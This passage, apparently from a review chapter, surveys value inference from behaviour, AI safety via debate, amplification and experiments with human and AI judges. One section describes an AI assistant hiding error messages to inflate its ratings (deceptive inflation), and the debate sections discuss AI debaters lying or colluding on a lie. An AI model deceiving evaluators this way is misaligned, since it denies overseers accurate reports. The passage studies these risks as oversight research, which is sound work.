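| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learned, without that starting point | 3% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the network began as a perfect planner, which is how Shah and colleagues put the "close to optimal" assumption into practice. Without that starting point, the inferred rewards were almost useless, yet the network was better at predicting what people would do on new maps. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, against 64% for the version that began as a perfect planner and collected far more reward. These results illustrate Christiano's point, and they show a much larger gap between prediction and inference than Milli and Dragan found.

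Neural networks plan only approximately, which reduced how much reward the learned planners recovered. For a person who planned perfectly, they recovered about 87% of the reward, while an exact planning program recovered 98%. The exact program, with no biases built in, also beat the learned planners on all five biased people who made no random errors. But for an unbiased person who did make random errors, it recovered only 9%, while the learned planners recovered about 90%. These results are more mixed than Shah and colleagues' conclusion that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. They all come from simulated people on simple maps, where the researchers knew the right answer.

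### How wrong can the human model be?

If every human model is somewhat wrong, it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes this for a machine with unlimited data. The inference tolerates no error if the model assumes perfect choices, but it tolerates some if the model assumes noisy rationality. With noisy rationality, the machine will correctly infer what is best for a person as long as she takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action sometimes, even if her choices don't follow the exponential formula. The woman who has never heard of café A fails this condition, because she never takes her best action.

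Often a machine also needs to know which of two imperfect plans is better. To get the whole ranking right, noisy rationality can tolerate only a wrong beta. If someone picks café A 73% of the time, an observer who assumes beta = 1 infers a difference in value of 1, and one who assumes beta = 3 infers a third. Both conclude that she prefers A. (A wrong beta mattered earlier because the observer had seen only one or two visits.)

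In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) then asked whether small errors in the model at least lead to small errors in the inferred values. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all courses of action identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. For noisy rationality and similar models, they proved that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce an error close to 1.

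In the café example with beta = 1, a person who values café A 0.01 more than café B chooses A 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the conclusion about which café she prefers. This mistake matters little if she barely cares, but someone who cares a lot and chooses almost at random would behave the same way.

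A slightly wrong discount factor can do more damage. In the standard model, each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same number, say 0.90. Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The delayed penalty counts as 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, so the two cancel and don't affect what a person does. An observer who assumes 0.90 therefore can't tell whether they are part of her values. But if her real discount factor is 0.91, the penalty counts as 910 and the visit is a net loss of 10. If both amounts are a thousand times as large, the loss is 10,000, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor, however small, no method of this kind can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of errors about how the world responds to a person's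 actions.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that inference usually fails. A single strange reward function is enough to break a guarantee, and a machine might reasonably treat enormous rewards for entering a room and enormous penalties for leaving it as unlikely. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions could help, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the person's real values. Without further assumptions about what people care about, an approximately correct human model doesn't guarantee that the inferred values will be approximately correct.

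Even a correct model of a person's bias may not be enough to infer their values. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally contains too little information to identify what would be best for them. Evans and colleagues could still draw useful conclusions because they considered only a handful of restaurants and a limited range of values for each.

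### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The same problem arises when people rate the work of an AI system. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who can't see everything the system did. In their main example, an AI assistant tries to install software and can hide the error messages. An evaluator who sees a log without errors doesn't know whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failure.

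In their human model, the evaluator is noisily rational about what she *believes* happened, so she compares the expected values of the two logs.

Suppose that a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched computer 0, and that the evaluator is 90% sure that a clean log means an untouched computer. She then expects a clean log to be worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. With beta = 1, she prefers the clean log to one with a visible error 99% of the time, even when both installations failed. Standard RLHF treats her answers as judgments of what happened, so it rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

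Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a system makes its work look better than it is, and overjustification when it spends effort on making a good impression, for instance by filling the log with needless detail. They prove that if any given state of the world looks the same to the evaluator every time it occurs, and training on her ratings leads to behaviour that isn't the best available, then that behaviour involves at least one of the two.

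A machine that knows what the evaluator believes can correct for some of this. In the example, it would know that the rating of a clean log mixes two possibilities:

0.9 × (value of untouched computer) + 0.1 × (value of hidden failure) = −0.5

The values 0 and −5 solve this equation, but so do −0.5 and −0.5, and the second solution makes hiding a failure harmless. If the machine also assumes that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, only the first solution remains. Lang and colleagues prove that the ambiguity disappears in some situations, but that in others enough remains to allow arbitrarily bad results. In small experiments, modelling what the evaluator could see improved performance. But they treat the evaluator's beliefs as known, and a real system would have to infer them.

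### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Each of these methods relies on assumptions that the data did not provide, about which values are likely or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They see their theorem as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They also point out that people constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, those who agree must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

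It is reasonable to assume that people don't always choose what they like least, even though this doesn't follow from the data. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, starting from a sensible planner raised the score from 3% to 86%. But this assumption isn't enough to explain harder cases, such as the person Evans and colleagues mention who smokes every day while wishing to quit. She may value health more and give in to temptation, or she may value smoking more and feel that she ought to say otherwise. Both explanations fit the assumption, but they call for different kinds of help.

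Seeing how a person reasons internally is not enough on its own to identify her values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by her cards. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and expect him to win, judging by his confidence. Reading the algorithm she follows would distinguish these explanations only if the reader knew which part of it stood for "chance of winning", and somebody would first have to work that out for a human brain.

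An observer could instead ask the smoker. If she calls her habit a mistake, that is new evidence, but its strength depends on another human model, one of how reliably people identify their own mistakes. Suppose the observer starts at 50:50 between the two explanations. If people's statements about their own mistakes are right 80% of the time, her answer moves the observer to 80:20 in favor of a mistake. If they are right half the time, the observer stays at 50:50. Somebody would need to know which of her choices really were mistakes to measure that reliability. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people overlook their own biases, and that their accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

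The pragmatic waiter also relies on a normative assumption, that the diner is trying to inform him. When he hears "spicy", he puts the odds at 60:40 for spicy noodles because he assumes that diners prefer helpful words. Now suppose that the diner says only true things but prefers the *less* helpful ones, which is the same speaker model with beta = −1. She says "spicy" two-thirds of the time if she wants soup and half the time if she wants the noodles, so the word now favours soup, 57:43. The waiter can't tell from the word alone which kind of diner he is serving.

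In most conversations, it is better to assume that the speaker is trying to be helpful. Unlike the assumption that people choose well, this one can also hold when they choose badly. The smoker may fail to quit and still be able to explain that she wants to. But she has to know what she wants, and the listener has to avoid reading more into her words than she meant. A pragmatic robot reads too much into what a person does when that person isn't trying to teach it.

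## How is debate meant to bring out what people would judge on reflection?

Debate is meant to correct a person's mistakes before she answers. When Irving and Askell ask for her preference "in light of argument S", somebody has to supply S, and a single adviser could choose to offer only the arguments that suit him. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) therefore proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge.

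### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues call the two systems Alice and Bob. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice and Bob receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "whoever said the most useful true thing".

The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If the judge sides with Alice with probability p, Alice's payoff is p and Bob's is 1 − p. Bob therefore has a reason to expose any mistake of Alice's that the judge would understand. Neither has to defend a falsehood, since they choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

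The systems learn by self-play, as programs for the board game Go do. They debate copies of themselves and do more of whatever wins. The debates are needed only for training, and afterwards the system can give just its opening answer. Because human time is expensive, another model can learn to predict the judges' verdicts and replace the judges in most of the training debates.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the honest debater wins, and a system that learns to win will learn to be honest. This hope is about the game's equilibria, the pairs of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. As a precise test, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) requires every equilibrium to lead to correct answers on almost all questions. The original paper doesn't prove this for human judges,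 and *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the original neither formalises nor analyses the game.

### Alaska or Bali

Suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and now Alaska looks better. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice has no answer, so she resigns and Bali wins.

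The judge might have felt sure after Alice's objection, but would have been wrong. So the debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, however confident the judge felt earlier.

Alice and Bob could also have argued about beaches, prices or jet lag. Everything they could have said forms a tree, in which each statement branches into the possible replies. On another branch, Alice says that Bali is too hot, Bob says that the judge would rather be too hot than too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. With ten possible statements at each of four turns, the tree would contain 10,000 debates, of which the judge reads only one.

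One debate can be enough if the debaters choose well. Alice wants to win, so she raises the objection she expects to work best. If it fails, the others would probably have failed too.

The strength of this evidence depends on how good Alice is at finding fatal objections. Suppose there are five possible objections to Bali, with a 50% chance that Bob can answer all of them and a 50% chance that exactly one is fatal. If Alice picks an objection at random, she will miss a fatal one four times out of five, so a win for Bob raises the probability that Bali has no fatal flaw only to 56%. If she finds a fatal objection 95% of the time when there is one, his win raises that probability to 95%, even though the judge might read exactly the same words in both cases.

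Two rules keep debates short. A debater who changes her answer loses, so Alice can't switch from Alaska to Hawaii. If Hawaii was the best answer, she should have started with it. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's claims. This second rule works less well when an answer rests on many pieces of weak evidence, and Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should then state how confident they are in each piece, so that the opponent can attack only overconfidence.

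"AI Safety via Debate" tests the game on images of handwritten digits, with a neural network as the judge. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to name one false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. When any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, the honest side won 74.4% of the time. The debaters could not lie about the pixels, so the honest side had a much easier task than it would in an argument in words.

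### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, in which the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time. If a question doubles in length, the program's running time grows by no more than a fixed factor. On its own, the judge can answer only questions it can solve quickly, a class called P. If an AI system proposes a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. One example is whether a round trip can visit every town on a map exactly once.

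A debate adds an opponent who looks for a flaw in the proposal, then a reply to the opponent, and so on. Alice has a winning strategy if

there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by Alice … such that the judge decides for Alice

Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge settle every question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

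Counting prime numbers shows how a simple check can settle a large question. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and claims four in 1–8, which is correct, and three in 9–16. Bob disputes the second count. Alice then claims two in 9–12 and one in 13–16, and Bob disputes the count for 9–12. She claims one in 9–10 and one in 11–12, and Bob disputes the count for 9–10. Alice now has to say which of those two numbers is prime. She says 9, and the judge checks that 9 = 3 × 3.

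The judge only had to add small numbers and test one of them. Each round halves the range, so about 30 rounds would settle a dispute over the number of primes up to a billion. If Alice had told the truth at the start, all her smaller claims could have been true, and Bob would have had no false claim to point out.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. If the calculation is a circuit with about a million logic gates, the judge reads only 23 bits. Twenty identify the gate Bob is pointing to, and the other three are that gate's two inputs and its output.

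These results assume that the judge is, in Irving and colleagues' words, "limited but free of error". A judge who got the last step wrong would pick the wrong winner, because by then the whole dispute depends on that step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for such errors, but in exchanges between a person and a single AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

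The original theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Later protocols, such as the one in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), relax the first assumption. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. In their model, the debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn it from verdicts. They find cases in which opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. They also prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many times as many wrong answers.

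However, the cooperating debaters have an advantage because in the model they share the goal of finding the truth. Irving and colleagues made the game competitive because they had no way to specify that goal directly. If both systems were rewarded for appearing honest, they could agree on a lie.

### Breaking hard questions into easier ones

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand an earlier proposal called iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe how a person can use it to train an AI system to answer questions that are too hard for her:

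1. The person breaks a question into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the AI system answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The system learns to give that answer directly, and the process starts again.

At first the system's answers are random, so the person can answer only the questions she could have managed alone. The system learns to copy these answers. She can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones that the system can now answer, and the system learns those harder answers too. If each question splits into three and the system learns perfectly, after ten such rounds it can answer questions that break down into 59,049 easy ones.

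How to design a transit system is too large a question for anyone to answer directly, so it becomes a set of smaller questions about usefulness, cost and risk. The question about cost leads to others, such as what similar projects cost to build. The person who combines the answers still has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh costs today against costs in the future. The AI system is supposed to learn her values from how she makes these value judgments.

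Christiano and colleagues present this as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning, because it does not need a model that separates people's values from their mistakes. A person makes each small judgment instead. The method works only if she can find useful subquestions and combine the answers sensibly. The experiments did not test whether people can do this, because a fixed program took the person's place. The five tasks were computing problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network.

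*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to rating an AI system's work, and calls it recursive reward modelling. A user trains a first agent by rating what it does, as in RLHF. That agent then helps her rate the work of a second agent, the second helps her rate a third, and so on. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, she would normally have to read every draft. Instead, agents she has already trained could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. She can rate this help herself, because summarising a plot is much easier than inventing one.

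This approach assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it unless the user also asks for an explanation. The user's assistants must also cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the ending makes sense, the novelist has no reason to write a good one. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the mistakes of early agents will grow as later agents build on their work.

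In theory, debate and amplification can solve similar problems, but debate needs less from the person. In amplification, the person has to think of the subquestion that would expose a mistake, while in debate the opponent looks for it. Suppose there are 1,000 holiday destinations and the judge can compare any two. Alice names one, and if a better one exists, Bob names it and wins. Amplification would split the same problem into comparisons of two destinations, which takes about ten levels.

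### Winning and informing

Neither of the two debate papers compares a debater with a speaker in the Rational Speech Acts model, but both choose words by predicting what the audience will conclude. Ignoring the effort of speaking, we can write their goals as

Speaker: maximise P(listener believes the truth | words)

Debater: maximise P(judge picks my side | words)

The diner's goal includes conveying the truth, because she wants the waiter to know which dish she wants. The debater is only trying to convince the judge, so a true statement helps only if the judge will find it more convincing than a false one after hearing the reply.

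An honest debater can lose with a true answer by misjudging what the listener knows. This happened in an informal debate that Irving and Askell describe, about a question in theoretical computer science. The judge misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't realise this, never corrected it, and lost. In a second debate, on another question, a judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side, though two debates are only limited evidence.

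Unlike the waiter, a machine that learns from debate takes the judge's verdict at face value, which assumes that judges change their minds for good reasons. A judge might switch to Bali for a good reason, such as learning about expedited passports, or for a bad one, such as Bob sounding confident. The verdict is the same either way, so we can't tell from it alone which reason the judge had, as with the explanations of why the woman goes to café B.

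One response is to rely less on persuasion. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial persuasion demands too much of the judge. In its method, AI systems narrow their disagreement to one point that a weaker judge can verify, though the judge must still get that point right. The method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

### Good judges and bad judges

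People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias. If Alice opens with something false that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Judges who drop a bias when somebody points it out will reach better verdicts, while those who enjoy hearing it confirmed will teach the debaters to confirm it. Debate would then work only for judges above a certain level of ability.

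A simplified game shows how a small difference between judges could lead to a large difference in how debaters learn to behave. Suppose the judge picks an honest debater over a liar 55% of the time, and each side wins half the time when both are honest or both lie. Honesty is then the better strategy against either kind of opponent, so successful training makes both debaters honest. If the judge picks the honest debater over the liar only 45% of the time, lying is the better strategy and both learn to lie.

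Using more judges can also help or hurt. If judges make mistakes independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 75% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time.

Real judges won't have a single success rate for all questions. Irving and Askell call the threshold "only intuition". They add that debate may partly work across a wide range of judge ability, or that the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges often fall below it. Irving and colleagues took the PSPACE argument as a sign that a threshold exists. But the theorem shows only that a judge who never makes a mistake is good enough, not how many mistakes would be too many.

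Debate may also affect human judges differently from the AI models that sometimes replace them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference in debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries.

### Experiments with people in every role

In 2019, AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters as well as the judge. Social scientists could then start studying judges without waiting for better AI. Irving and Askell wanted to know for which kinds of questions and judges the winning strategy is honest.

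Suitable questions for debate experiments are hard to find. The experimenters must know the right answer, but the judge must not, and the false answer has to be plausible. The debaters should know more than the judge, but the judge still needs some facts to check. If one debater could prove the answer within the time limit, the experiment would not test debate.

An early prototype used a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the debaters could see. They could describe it and draw rectangles to show where things were, and each could reveal one pixel. In one example, the liar claims that part of a dog's floppy ear is a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater asks why there are bricks where the cat's head should be. The liar says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks, but then there should be a visible edge, and there isn't one, so the liar gives up.

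The honest side usually won these informal games, but perhaps only because people are slow to invent details. A judge could ask both debaters to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for someone looking at a real dog and hard for someone inventing a cat. An AI system might invent details as quickly as an honest debater could list real ones.

Irving and Askell also suggest debates between two experts with a layperson as judge, and debates on subjects where people have known biases. In a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés with white-sounding and African American-sounding names. A debate experiment could test whether judges drop this bias when somebody points it out. Nobody knows which applicants deserve an interview, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference.

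Another aim is to find or train better judges. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that a short course in probability improved people's forecasts for at least a year. Irving and Askell hope that there are also "superjudges" of debates. Researchers would need to show that a good judge in one subject is also good in others, since they eventually want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody can check.

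They worry mainly that an experiment might make debate look reliable when it isn't. Experts are used to explaining what they believe and may be poor liars. If the dishonest side loses for that reason, researchers learn little about an AI system that has practised lying whenever lying helped it win. They would therefore have to train the human debaters on both sides before testing the judges, and even then someone might later find a more convincing lie.

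## Do human judges reach better verdicts after an AI debate?

Since Irving and Askell proposed experiments with human debaters, language models have learned to argue in ordinary language, and several research groups have shown the models' debates to human judges. The experimenters use questions with known answers so that they can score the verdicts. They usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, whereas in the original proposal both debaters choose their own answers.

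The usual baseline for judges' accuracy after a debate is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed this baseline as a worst case of RLHF, where a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Their consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

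### When only the debaters have read the story

In the earliest results, from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* attributes this to the debates being short and held without full access to the information.

Michael and colleagues used the same collection of questions, but let debates run longer and hid the text from the judge completely. The debaters read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers and whatever the debaters wrote. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the program highlighted real quotations so that nobody could invent one. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided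 whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who stops at 50:50 scores −1. A judge who is 90% sure of the right answer scores −0.15, but one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.3, so judges have an incentive to report honest probabilities.

When people debated, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. When GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two methods. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving as a consultant or at arguing as a debater.

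They found that in 46% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or just after changing sides, which left the debaters no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Greater skill at arguing should therefore make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

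The judges were not typical, because the nineteen people who took turns as debaters and judges included twelve members of a university debating team and six of the researchers. The researchers also added consultancy several months after the debates began, so the two conditions were not perfectly matched.

Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that human judges reached better verdicts after language models debated about a text the judges could not see. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) puts those judges' accuracy at up to 88%. In Khan's study, making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, as the theory of debate predicts if true answers are easier to defend.

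### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had never seen the stories being debated, so they rarely started with an opinion. In 91% of debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. To find out what happens when judges do have opinions, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. These judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, including one that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

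Each judge first said whether they thought the claim was true. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o, both with relevant sources, then argued over it for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
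|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, as much because consultancy lowered their accuracy as because debate raised it. Among sceptical judges, debate's lead over consultancy was just under five points and was not statistically significant.

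The consultancy average combines two large, opposite effects. Combining the figures Rahman and colleagues report shows that a consultant arguing for the right answer raised judges' accuracy from 62% to 84%, while one arguing for the wrong answer lowered it from 61% to 37%. Of the judges who began with the right answer and had a consultant who argued against it, half abandoned it. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 23% of consultancy sessions but only 9% of debates.

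Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Always saying "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. After consultancies, their stated confidence was therefore less informative than always saying "50%", and after debates it was only slightly more informative.

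However, the experiment was a fairly weak test of prior belief, because people's general view of the pandemic made little difference to how often their first answer was right. The sceptics started out about two points less accurate than the mainstream group in the debate sessions and four points less in the consultancy sessions.

### Questions without a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* (October 2026), Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no privileged documents. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research into them and later decided they were not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has built a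 reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement.

About half the participants in each condition held the correct general belief and the rest held the mistaken one. In the main debate condition, each participant chose a statement, read a single debate and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Converting the reported percentages into people gives:

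| Condition | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 92 people | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy, 80 people | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

The rise with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), so a change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect. But the debate group began below 50%, so its accuracy would have improved even if everyone had answered at random the second time. Better evidence comes from who changed their answers. After debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After consultancy the rates were 41% and 44%, so people were about equally likely to switch whether they had been wrong or right. Consultancy also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than debate did.

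The 16-point gain probably overstates the typical benefit. Two further groups read the same kind of debate alone and answered again before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, and neither rise was significant by itself. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 59%.

Debate helped judges with mistaken general beliefs, but most of them were still wrong about the specific statement. In the main debate group, their accuracy on that statement rose from 20% to 44%, while accuracy among judges with the right general belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change is statistically significant by itself.

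The questions have a weakness too. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no experts in these fields verified them.

### Votes and discussions

To test whether a majority would do better than one judge, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. They formed the groups after collecting the data, so the members never met. A majority vote was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65%.

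Most of that improvement came from reading the debate, which every judge did alone. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would reach a correct majority 65% of the time, so the vote was expected to add only a few points, and it did. Voting also did not correct mistakes that group members shared. Groups in which most people held the right general belief ended at 83% accuracy, compared with 42% for groups in which most held the wrong one.

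Discussing the debate did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In another condition, 127 people read a debate, then discussed it for three to ten minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it, although their confidence rose from 66 to 71. A further 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

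Confidence was still useful in deciding whose verdict to trust. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were answering, those who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. A supervisor could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, but only 28% of verdicts would meet a confidence threshold of 85%.

### AI models as judges

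Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers may prefer to use AI models instead. Carro and colleagues' results give mixed support for doing so. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 47%.

Most of these models already knew many of the answers. The researchers therefore also instructed models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief, so that some judges would have something to correct. Debate widened the gap between the two versions of Claude. The one with the right belief rose from 91% to 93%, while the one with the wrong belief fell from 13% to 8%. Debate improved both versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

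Copies of a single model also made poor juries. When three copies of Claude discussed a debate, those in the minority often adopted the majority's view, whether or not it was correct. Requiring them to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers also gave these judges different demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped.

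Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged their COVID-19 debates correctly 70% of the time, about as often as people did. When they gave it personas matching the human judges, including the judges' beliefs about the pandemic, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. So an AI judge's performance depends heavily on the model, the questions and the instructions. Newer models have since superseded many of the AI judges used in these experiments.

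### Agreeing with the model

A person working with an AI system can score higher than either would alone, without catching any of the system's errors. Suppose she knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives her about 47 right. A model alone gets 65 right, with its mistakes spread evenly across the questions. If she answers the 30 herself and copies the model on the other 70, she gets about 75 right.

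Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that this explains part of an influential earlier success. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a single language model, with no opposing debater, answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, accuracy was highest when people had not talked to the model. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one.

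This does not prove that people were deferring, because longer conversations may indicate harder questions. The pattern was also absent for questions about stories, where people had too little time to read the text and could rarely know the answer themselves. But the explanation implies that if a later model knows everything the person knows, her 30 answers no longer add anything, and the team does no better than the model.

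Recchia and colleagues then tried a simple form of debate. They gave 192 people difficult two-option questions and let them talk to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Half of the people also read one AI-written argument for each answer, with no rebuttals. People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others were right 69% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so using its answers directly would have been at least as accurate.

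Their main experiment gave people more time and an outside source of evidence. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 answered each question first and was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes per question checking its answer online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to investigate. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others.

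After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. One participant wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be correct.

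It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident in an answer when a search finds nothing against it. Suppose a searcher thinks there is a 75% chance that the model is right, and that her search would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time. If she finds no problem, her confidence should rise to 81%. But when the answer is wrong, she should find the problem in 30% of cases and lose all confidence in it, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 57%. The participants' average rose instead, so they must have missed contrary evidence or given too much weight to evidence that seemed to support the model.

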